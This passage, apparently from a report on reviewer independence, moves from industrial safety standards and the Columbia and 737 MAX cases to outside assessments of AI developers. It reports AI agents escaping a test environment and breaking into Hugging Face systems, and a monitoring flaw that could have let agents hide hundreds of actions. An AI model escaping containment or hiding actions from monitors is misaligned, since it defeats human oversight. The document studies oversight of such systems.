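| Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| One death, or serious permanent injury | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

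An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under review, and an independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has separate management and other resources, but it does not have to be another company. IEC allows a firm to use its own specialists if they are separate enough from the main development. A firm may also choose a lower level of independence than the table recommends if it records why.

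A second table, for the design and construction of the safety system, follows the same pattern but uses safety integrity levels. These run from 1 to 4, and a higher level means a more reliable safety function. The depot needs a shut-off that fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, which is on the boundary between levels 3 and 4. Level 4 requires an independent organisation, and so does level 3 if the design is novel or complex. Since a large release of ammonia could also kill many of the families across the road, the director should look for an independent organisation. The owner's central safety group might qualify if it has its own managers and budget.

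Other industries set different thresholds. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the scheme for American mines and reduces it to three levels. It recommends a third party wherever a failure could cause life-threatening injury, whereas IEC may accept an independent person where the likely result is a single death. It also recommends that third parties do the follow-up assessments once the equipment is in service, which matters because engineers keep changing software for years.

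The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has four grades of reviewer independence, from I0 to I3. A review is recommended at I0 and compulsory from I1 up, and the reviewer must always be someone other than the author. At I2 the reviewer must also not report to the same direct superior as the authors, and at I3 the reviewer must be independent of the authors' department in management, resources and authority to release the product. For the overall safety assessment, the grade depends on how dangerous a malfunction would be, and the most dangerous functions need I3. The analysis that decides how dangerous a function is needs an I3 review whatever its conclusion, because a team could otherwise underrate its own hazard and qualify for a less independent reviewer.

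None of these ladders deals with each tie separately. Suppose the depot's project manager picks a consultancy, pays it from the project budget and gives it the design team's diagram, which leaves out the shared valve. The consultancy is an independent organisation, but the manager controls its fee and it is working from the team's faulty diagram.

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, is more useful here because it divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and, where possible, use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they test it for errors that would mislead both groups. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developers' permission.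 Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget and can stop the developers from diverting it. Changing who pays the depot's consultancy would give it the financial independence it lacks, but it would still have little technical independence.

These standards do not directly give the right grade for an AI developer. According to the university text *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. Still, IEC's reasons for choosing the stricter column include little experience with similar designs, great complexity, new technology and a lack of standardised features, all of which apply to a frontier AI model.

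### The independent safety assessor

In Britain, a reviewer of this kind is usually called an independent safety assessor. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) requires assessors who adopt it to make sure nothing could cast doubt on their impartiality. Its guidance recommends that they declare and justify their independence in writing, include subcontractors in the declaration, and tell the client in writing if a conflict arises later. It also warns of pressure from the assessor's own employer. A consultancy that hopes for more work from the depot has reason to want an easy review.

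The code limits advice much as Froome does. If the client rejects an assessor's judgement, the assessor must do everything reasonable to make sure that those responsible for the system's safety know the implications, which is important when the assessor has no veto.

A written declaration is useful mainly for the facts it contains, such as fees, past employers and other contracts, because other people can check them. The assessor's own belief in their impartiality is worth much less, since the hired agents in Moore's experiment also thought that serving a client had barely affected them.

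British nuclear operators have similar rules for reviewers on their own staff. The Safety Directors Forum's *The UK Nuclear Industry Good Practice Guide To Independent Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as independent of the operational line. Good practice in the industry is also to keep safety-case reviewers out of the project's line management, to put a buffer between their funding and the project's budget, and to stop them advising the project they will review. The buffer matters most when a review runs over time, because a project manager who had to approve every extra week could end an inconvenient review without disputing its findings.

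The regulator, ONR, lets each operator design its own arrangements for independent challenge but expects the operator to be able to show why they are appropriate. Under guidance from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), when managers ignore a concern, overseers first write formally to the line manager and ask for a plan of action. If little happens, they write to someone more senior, such as the plant manager or the chief nuclear officer.

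### When two people miss the same error

A second reader adds little if they miss the same errors as the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that an author checking their own safety case misses 20 per cent of its serious errors and a reviewer would miss 30 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent of the errors get past both people.

If the misses are related, the calculation needs another term. Call the author's miss rate *a*, the reviewer's *b*, and the correlation between their misses *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated. Then:

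Share missed by both = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.21), or about 0.15. Out of 100 serious errors, the author leaves 20. A reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the author's reduces these to 6, but one who tends to miss the same errors as the author leaves 15. Both reviewers find 70 per cent of errors working alone, so a test of individual skill would not distinguish them.

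Reviewers who are formally separate can still miss errors if they share the assumptions of the people whose work they review. At the depot, a reviewer from another company might have learned from the same textbook to treat two level sensors as two independent safeguards. That reviewer would carefully check each sensor's failure rate but might never ask what the sensors are connected to.

Nobody has established a typical correlation for safety reviews. It may be higher or lower than 0.5, but a software experiment suggests it is unlikely to be zero. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. They ran each program on a million test cases, and the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone,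 so even people working separately tend to make mistakes in the same places.

A reviewer can make their errors less correlated with the producer's by working out how the system might fail before reading the producer's account. Froome expects assessors to do some analysis of their own, such as a separate estimate of how reliable the software is. A team can also include someone from another discipline, since an instrument engineer and a pipework engineer will probably miss different faults at the depot.

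### Columbia and the safety staff who depended on the programme

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

Representatives of NASA's safety organisation attended the meetings about the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its August 2003 report that they had gone along with the analysis instead of challenging it. It also found that the safety organisations supporting the shuttle depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding, which weakened them as independent advisers. They could do little detailed analysis themselves, so in a dispute the programme's engineers nearly always had more information. Although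 they were a separate department on the organisation chart, they lacked financial independence and had little technical independence, as IEEE 1012 uses those terms.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on every waiver and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would therefore have considerably more power than a British safety assessor. The Board evidently doubted that advice alone would have much effect on a programme under pressure to fly, and NASA's history supports that view. The commission on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster had already called for a stronger and more independent safety office, but the headquarters office that followed mostly set policy and had little direct control over safety work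 on the shuttle.

NASA first set up a technical authority under its chief engineer. It later split the role among engineering, safety and medical staff, whose funding and chain of command are separate from those of the programmes they oversee.

### The 737 MAX and reviewers inside the company

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

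The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some certification work to manufacturers' employees. It once appointed these employees individually, and they reported to the FAA. Under a newer system, Boeing selected and managed its own unit of about 1,500 employees who could act for the FAA, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the 737 MAX certification plans to this unit.

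A committee of the House of Representatives reported on the crashes in September 2020. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the unit members who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot also took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing employed them and controlled their careers, so they had almost every tie listed in the table above.

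Cutting those ties might not have been enough. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and correct it. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in making this assumption but had not tested how pilots would cope with the several alarms the fault sets off. A reviewer on the FAA's own staff, using the same guidance, could well have accepted the analysis.

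In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and forbids the manufacturer to interfere with the members' work. The FAA must also itself review the assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates decisions on certain critical design features. Boeing reorganised its unit so that members no longer reported to the managers whose aircraft they were judging. An expert panel appointed under the law reported in February 2024 that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

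The FAA has continued to delegate certification work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's authority for three years, and that September it again allowed Boeing to issue some of the certificates that individual 737 MAX aircraft need before delivery, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The reforms have mostly weakened line managers' control over the reviewers, but Boeing still pays them.

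### Objections to outside review

Regulators and companies often defend internal reviewers by arguing that outsiders know less. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. The finding on *Columbia* also supports this defense, since the safety staff were too poorly informed to win an argument.

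The correlation example can be used to estimate how much knowledge a company can give up in exchange for a more separate reviewer. An outsider who misses half of all errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the author's, leaves 10 of the 100. A more skilled insider who misses only 30 per cent, but shares the author's assumptions, leaves 15. The outsider remains the better choice until their miss rate reaches about 76 per cent, above which their separation no longer makes up for their lack of knowledge.

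Outsiders can also learn a design if the producer lets them. IEC gives assessors access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment, but time is often scarcer than access. Lundteigen describes a typical assessment in the process industry, in which one or two people prepare for a few days, then visit for one or two days and check a sample of the main documents. That may be enough for a plant built from certified parts, but a week is too short to master an unfamiliar design. A company with a limited budget may do better to pay for more of a reviewer's time than to move the review from an independent department to an independent organisation.

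Review may also make producers careless, because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. In the example, an author working alone leaves 20 errors. If the reviewer shares the author's assumptions and misses about three quarters of whatever the author missed, the author's miss rate has to rise only from 20 to 26 per cent to cancel the benefit of the review. If the reviewer's misses were unrelated to the author's, it would have to rise to 67 per cent. Review is therefore most likely to do harm when the reviewer catches few of the errors the author missed.

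The law leaves responsibility with the operator, but a legal duty does not guarantee careful work. If a safety case relies on peer checks, ONR expects it to justify its claims for them with evidence about what affects people's reliability in that task. The depot could have its design team complete and sign its own check before the reviewer sees anything, then count the errors the reviewer finds. If the count rises from one project to the next, the team may be leaving its checking to the reviewer.

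Reviewers who start out independent may also come to share the producer's view. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, so even a public regulator with no fee at stake can be captured. Froome observes that private assessors may hesitate to pursue a problem if they think the project resents the review, and that a project may keep an ineffective assessor because dismissing one would look like interference. For both problems, he suggests judging assessors by how much of the safety argument they have examined, which a third party can verify.

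Replacing reviewers after a fixed term also helps. American law requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to step down after five years. However, each new reviewer has to learn the system again, which makes the first objection stronger. A team can reduce this problem by replacing one member at a time. A single small project would probably benefit more from having someone outside the project choose the reviewer, and from sending the findings to the producer, the risk acceptor and the regulator at the same time so that nobody can privately negotiate their removal.

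## Agreeing terms with outside reviewers of AI developers

Nuclear and aviation regulators can demand access to the companies they oversee. Outside reviewers of AI developers mostly rely on a contract they negotiate with the developer. A reviewer from an entirely separate organisation may still see only what the developer shows them and publish only what it approves.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists seven questions that a contract with outside reviewers has to settle: what the reviewers will examine, how they will gather information, how long they will stay, when they will come, what terms will protect their access and independence, what they may publish, and where they can take a serious concern. Most of these researchers work at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy.

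### From testing models to working inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested AI models over the internet, through much the same interface that customers use. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem. That is a lot of access for a test of this kind, but METR could learn little from it about how well OpenAI supervises the models its own staff use.

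In an embedded assessment, outside reviewers work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when a member of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents (models that do long tasks on their own). According to Charnock and colleagues, the tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and the company fixed one of them within a day. METR thought an outsider without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice one of the others.

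In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, went to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behavior. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters in October that these two researchers had found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

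In September, after the break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered an outside team desks, company laptops and lasting permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access". In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models work covertly against their developers), Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside a model as it runs).

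Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out Apollo's side of the agreement, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's. Anthropic has a standing arrangement of a different kind under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which outside organisations read its risk reports and publish their comments, without necessarily working inside the company.

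| Arrangement | Reviewers and time | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risk reports under Anthropic's policy | At least one organisation, asked to comment within 30 days | The report, redacted only for legal reasons | Anything except confidential information |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Part of the live monitoring system | Findings inside a wider METR report, with some context removed |
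| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face break-in | Three people for six days | Records of what the agents did, but not the model itself | A detailed report from which OpenAI could remove almost anything non-public |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Two people over three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, with confidential details redacted |
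| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only |

### Who chooses and pays

In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully under a system in which plants neither chose nor paid them. AI developers still choose their reviewers. Anthropic's policy requires the company to consult its board about the choice and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust this power and the power to request a review of a risk report. The trust can reject a reviewer it considers too friendly, but it can only judge the reviewers the company proposes.

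Anthropic also requires that neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work have a financial interest in Anthropic, and that the reviewers not be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. The same applies to their managers. The policy is looser about income. Its example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend *entirely* on Anthropic and similar companies. A consultancy that earned half its income from AI developers would pass that test, though it could lose much of that income by annoying them.

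Transluce is not accepting any payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes the most obvious reason for leniency. But OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace, and computing is expensive in this work. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face break-in cost about $400,000 in model usage, which few non-profits could easily afford. A reviewer that takes no fee may also want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but had not settled its details when they announced the pilot. Transluce may well be negotiating access for that assessment while it finishes its report on the pilot.

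*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they know the problem at first hand but would also benefit from more demand for audits.

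OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this kind of control as a main reason to doubt the programme. But such control has a respectable precedent. Charnock and colleagues point out that states must consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. The main concern is that a developer could reject someone for being a sharp critic. A short list of permitted grounds for refusal, and a public note of each refusal, would make that harder to do quietly.

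Goodfire's position is less clear than Transluce's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, and their "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. This could be very useful to OpenAI, but it is closer to engineering support than to review. Under Froome's rule about advice, a team that helps to fix a model shouldn't then judge whether the model is safe.

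### Scope and access

A developer that chooses the questions for outside reviewers can leave out awkward ones. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to. METR made its own proposal in October, asking for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

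Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers should examine, at a minimum, how the developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls limit those agents, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. All three areas concern models that the company uses itself, which are hard to study from outside. The researchers concede that this scope leaves out other important subjects, such as how well a company protects its models from theft.

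Apollo's assignment is narrow but unusually precise. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could support or undermine each one, much like a claim in a safety case. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before on stress-testing OpenAI's training against covert misbehaviour. That experience should save time, but it also means Apollo shares some of OpenAI's assumptions, which can lead both to miss the same error.

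Once the scope is fixed, reviewers need several kinds of evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining direct tests of systems, conversations with staff and internal documents, because each can expose gaps in the others. For example, a written procedure might require staff to read every serious alert within an hour, but the logs could show that nobody opened half of them, and an engineer might explain that the alerts go to a disbanded team.

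OpenAI's most visible restrictions on evidence apply to conversations. Boise State Public Radio reported that Apollo may speak freely only to employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the list.

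This restriction matters most for an employee whose concern managers have dismissed. Charnock and colleagues observe that staff may tell on-site reviewers things they have not told management, and list this among the risks developers will want to control. Such disclosures are also one of the main reasons for having reviewers on site. An employee who knows the company will hear about the conversation first is likely to keep quiet.

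Developers have reason to set conditions on outside review, since a reviewer could overhear plans valuable to a competitor and stolen credentials could expose a model to attackers. During the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. Bank supervisors accept similar conditions. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable office at the bank they are examining and have read-only access to its systems. Such rules can control what information leaves the building without limiting what reviewers see there.

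Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant requests for access made during a review unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should explain to the reviewer. Transluce's terms let OpenAI decide each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing this should discourage unreasonable refusals, but it won't help with systems or documents that the reviewers never learn about.

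### How much confidence a review deserves

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation. An auditor at the top level, AAL-4, could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

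They describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. For the leading companies, they suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal. AAL-2 audits use more non-public information, rely less on the company's own claims, and look more broadly at risks across the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for both technical and organisational reasons.

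The November agreements at OpenAI seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The assessors will see far more internal material than a tester using a customer interface, but each covers a limited subject and OpenAI controls what they receive. Even when a developer cooperates, its records may be incomplete. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Because they were on site, they could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and they requested a fuller set. They still could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

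The three reviewers were also short of time. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to get through, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Even with excellent access, a review can be weak if the contract provides too few people to use it.

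### When the review happens and how long it lasts

Anthropic's policy requires a review only if two conditions hold: the risk report covers a model that the company has concluded can automate AI research to a specified degree, and the public version omits so much that outside researchers could not properly judge the conclusions. A model's ability to help make biological weapons would not by itself meet the first condition. The trust could partly fill this gap by using its power to request a review.

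Even a compulsory review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the risk report and then send it to the board and the trust. The external reviewer receives it within a week of that and has 30 days to comment, so the comments could arrive 37 days after the board first saw the report. By then the company may have been selling the models for months, because it publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release. Anthropic says it will try to move the external review ahead of the board's, and may later require this. It should move the review earlier, so that whoever accepts the risk can take the reviewer's objections into account.

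Setting the length of an embedded assessment involves a similar compromise. A fixed period is easy to plan for, but reviewers may run out of time just as they find something interesting. The Hugging Face investigation was due to take two days on site but took six, because OpenAI agreed to two further visits. A more flexible contract would let the work continue until the reviewers had answered agreed questions, up to a maximum length.

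Findings about AI systems go out of date quickly. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and the company was expanding it while they worked. The public summary came out three months later, on 22 October. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions their conclusions depend on, and want the conclusions to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. For example, a finding about a monitoring system might lapse when the developer gives its agents new permissions.

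Charnock and colleagues would prefer reviewers to stay permanently, like the government inspectors at American nuclear plants, each of which has at least two. Permanent reviewers could follow a repair to completion and would not need weeks to learn the systems each time, but they might become too friendly with their hosts. The researchers suggest having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings periodically, which would be cheaper than regularly replacing the whole team. Finding enough people is the greater difficulty, since few organisations can do this work and their staff would have to give up other research.

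If reviewers can't be on site permanently, somebody has to decide when they next visit. If the developer decides, it may invite them when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule avoids this but gives the developer time to prepare. Reviews triggered by events, such as a serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities, put the effort where it is most useful, but usually only the developer will know that the event has happened. Food and drug inspectors deal with these problems by turning up unannounced. An AI developer would find that harder to accommodate because it has to vet visitors and set up their devices, but it could vet a team in advance and leave the date open.

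### Redaction and the right to publish

A developer can have a lot of control over an outside reviewer's report. For example, METR stated at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because METR had received sensitive information. This disclosure is useful, but readers cannot tell whether the approval process changed anything in the post.

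In the summer pilot, OpenAI received the full 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. They told reporters they expected more transparency in future.

Hidden redactions do more damage than visible ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 of every 100 reviews find a serious fault and that developers quietly remove it from 30 of those 40 reports. Readers then see 90 reports that appear clean, but a third of them conceal a serious fault. If reviewers may say that a redaction affected their conclusions, readers can identify those 30 reports without learning what the fault was, and can trust the other 60 more.

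The November agreements are better in this respect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions made a meaningful difference.

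Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The strongest argument for embedding reviewers is that they can examine the risks of internal use, but the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the models that pose those risks. The full findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them.

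The other restriction is that Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. There is a fair reason for this, since an employee may be mistaken or describing something out of date, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

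Anthropic's written policy gives reviewers more freedom to publish. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review. The company also asks them to judge its redactions, particularly whether any concern a point where they disagree with the report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version is misleading. It is less clear how well this would work in a dispute, because the company still decides what counts as confidential.

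OpenAI's September principles include time for a developer to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but it needs an end date, or a company could postpone an unwelcome report by leaving the repair unfinished. Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which let a developer stop publication. They accept that such a clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but recommend against letting developers block findings. If findings were blocked, readers would learn only that a review had taken place, and might be wrongly reassured.

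### Taking a serious concern further

Reviewers who find something dangerous need to reach someone with the power to act on it. METR's public account of its pilot at Anthropic described no formal procedure for this. Anthropic responded quickly, so the lack of one did no harm that time, but METR would have had no agreed next step if the company had refused.

Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or it can go directly to the committee. This resembles the procedure in nuclear plants, where overseers write to increasingly senior managers until they get an answer. Charnock and colleagues would add a named senior employee responsible for the company's response, a published plan for dealing with the recommendations and, in exceptional cases, a report to a government body. Developers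 are unlikely to volunteer for government reporting, since it could lead to an investigation.

A reviewer can also publish a damning report and see nothing change. Anthropic wants the public and its staff to take its reviewers' opinions seriously, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. Denying reviewers a veto is acceptable, and British safety assessors don't have one either. But the Ministry of Defence requires anyone who rejects independent advice to justify doing so in writing, and AI developers could easily adopt the same rule.

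Individual reviewers need protection as well. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the contract preserve reviewers' rights as whistleblowers and include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over honest work within the agreed scope. Without these terms, a cautious reviewer might leave out a test or soften a sentence for fear of a lawsuit.

### The dispute over OpenAI's programme

Much of the criticism in November was that the programme fell short of Altman's promise in September, and on that narrow point the critics are right. Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Thezvi welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but reached the same conclusion. Mother Jones was harsher, objecting that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what the investigators could see. Its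 publisher is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses, but the terms the article objects to appear in the assessors' own announcements.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, answered that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it had chosen because they mattered most for testing important safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The claim about standards is only partly true, because the AI Evaluator Forum, an association in this field, has published minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use them to document the terms it worked under. Starting with small pilots is still reasonable, and Anthropic's first one involved a single person.

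The dispute became more heated because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October. They said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI says the programme is a first phase that it intends to expand. The employees' fears do not establish why they were dismissed, and recently dismissed employees may judge a company harshly. But Korbak knew better than most what outside reviewers need. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in 2027, which should make it clearer whether he was right about the company's intentions.

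### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI usually requires developers that sign it to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models. An evaluator can test a model through an ordinary interface, so this requirement does not by itself give evaluators access inside the company.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. They must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. This is an audit in the narrow sense, since a company could comply fully and still have a weak safety argument. Developers hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Anthropic's policy provides for a similar yearly third-party check, explicitly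 of procedure and not results.

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers write these summaries themselves, so embedded reviewers could make them more reliable by checking the evidence behind them.

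The law can also discourage openness. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A company facing such a case has a reason to limit what reviewers write down. The contract can reduce this concern by requiring reviewers to tell the developer about any legal demand and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential, but the court may refuse.

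President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its commitment under the accord to independent assessment of its safety controls. Thezvi considers that plausible. This suggests that the accord demands little, since the same programme falls well short of what Altman had promised 17 days earlier. Because the accord has no legal force, nobody could sue a company under it for abandoning such a programme, though the company would face embarrassment and might anger the president.

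## Writing acceptance criteria before results are seen

Even with full access, reviewers can't tell whether a system passed its tests unless someone has defined passing. A threshold such as "fails at most once in 1,000 uses" isn't enough, because people can still disagree after seeing the results about what counts as a use, what counts as a failure, and whether the test equipment caused a particular failure. A criterion record is a dated document, written before testing starts, that sets out the answers.

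### What goes into a criterion record

Suppose the fertiliser depot wants an AI system to stop the tanker pump when the ammonia tank is full, which the drivers do now. (The depot has meanwhile given each level sensor its own valve.) The tank receives 500 deliveries a year, and about once a year a driver leaves the pump running. The claim that the tank will overflow no more than once in 10,000 years depends on that rate, so the AI system may leave the pump running in at most 1 delivery in 500. Testing it on enough real deliveries would take years, so the depot will use a simulator. Because no simulator matches a real yard exactly, the director sets a stricter limit of 1 in 1,000.

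| Entry | What the depot writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system leaves the pump running after the tank is full in at most 1 delivery in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence |
| System version | The release under test, including its AI model, its instructions and its connections to the sensors and pump |
| Test conditions | Simulated deliveries drawn at random from three years of logs, with the weather, tanker sizes and sensor faults of the day |
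| Sample size | 2,995 valid runs |
| Scoring rule | A run fails if the pump is still going five seconds after the tank is full, even if a level sensor then closes a valve |
| Threshold | No failures |
| Safety margin | The safety case can tolerate 1 in 500, twice the rate in the claim |
| Invalid runs | Only runs in which the simulator crashed or lost data; a technician who cannot see the result decides, and the team repeats and reports each one |
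| Ambiguous runs | Count as failures |
| Decision after each outcome | No failures: the evidence goes to the reviewer. Any failure, or too few valid runs by the closing date: the drivers keep the job |
| Author, approver and date | The controls engineer, the site director, and a date before the first run |

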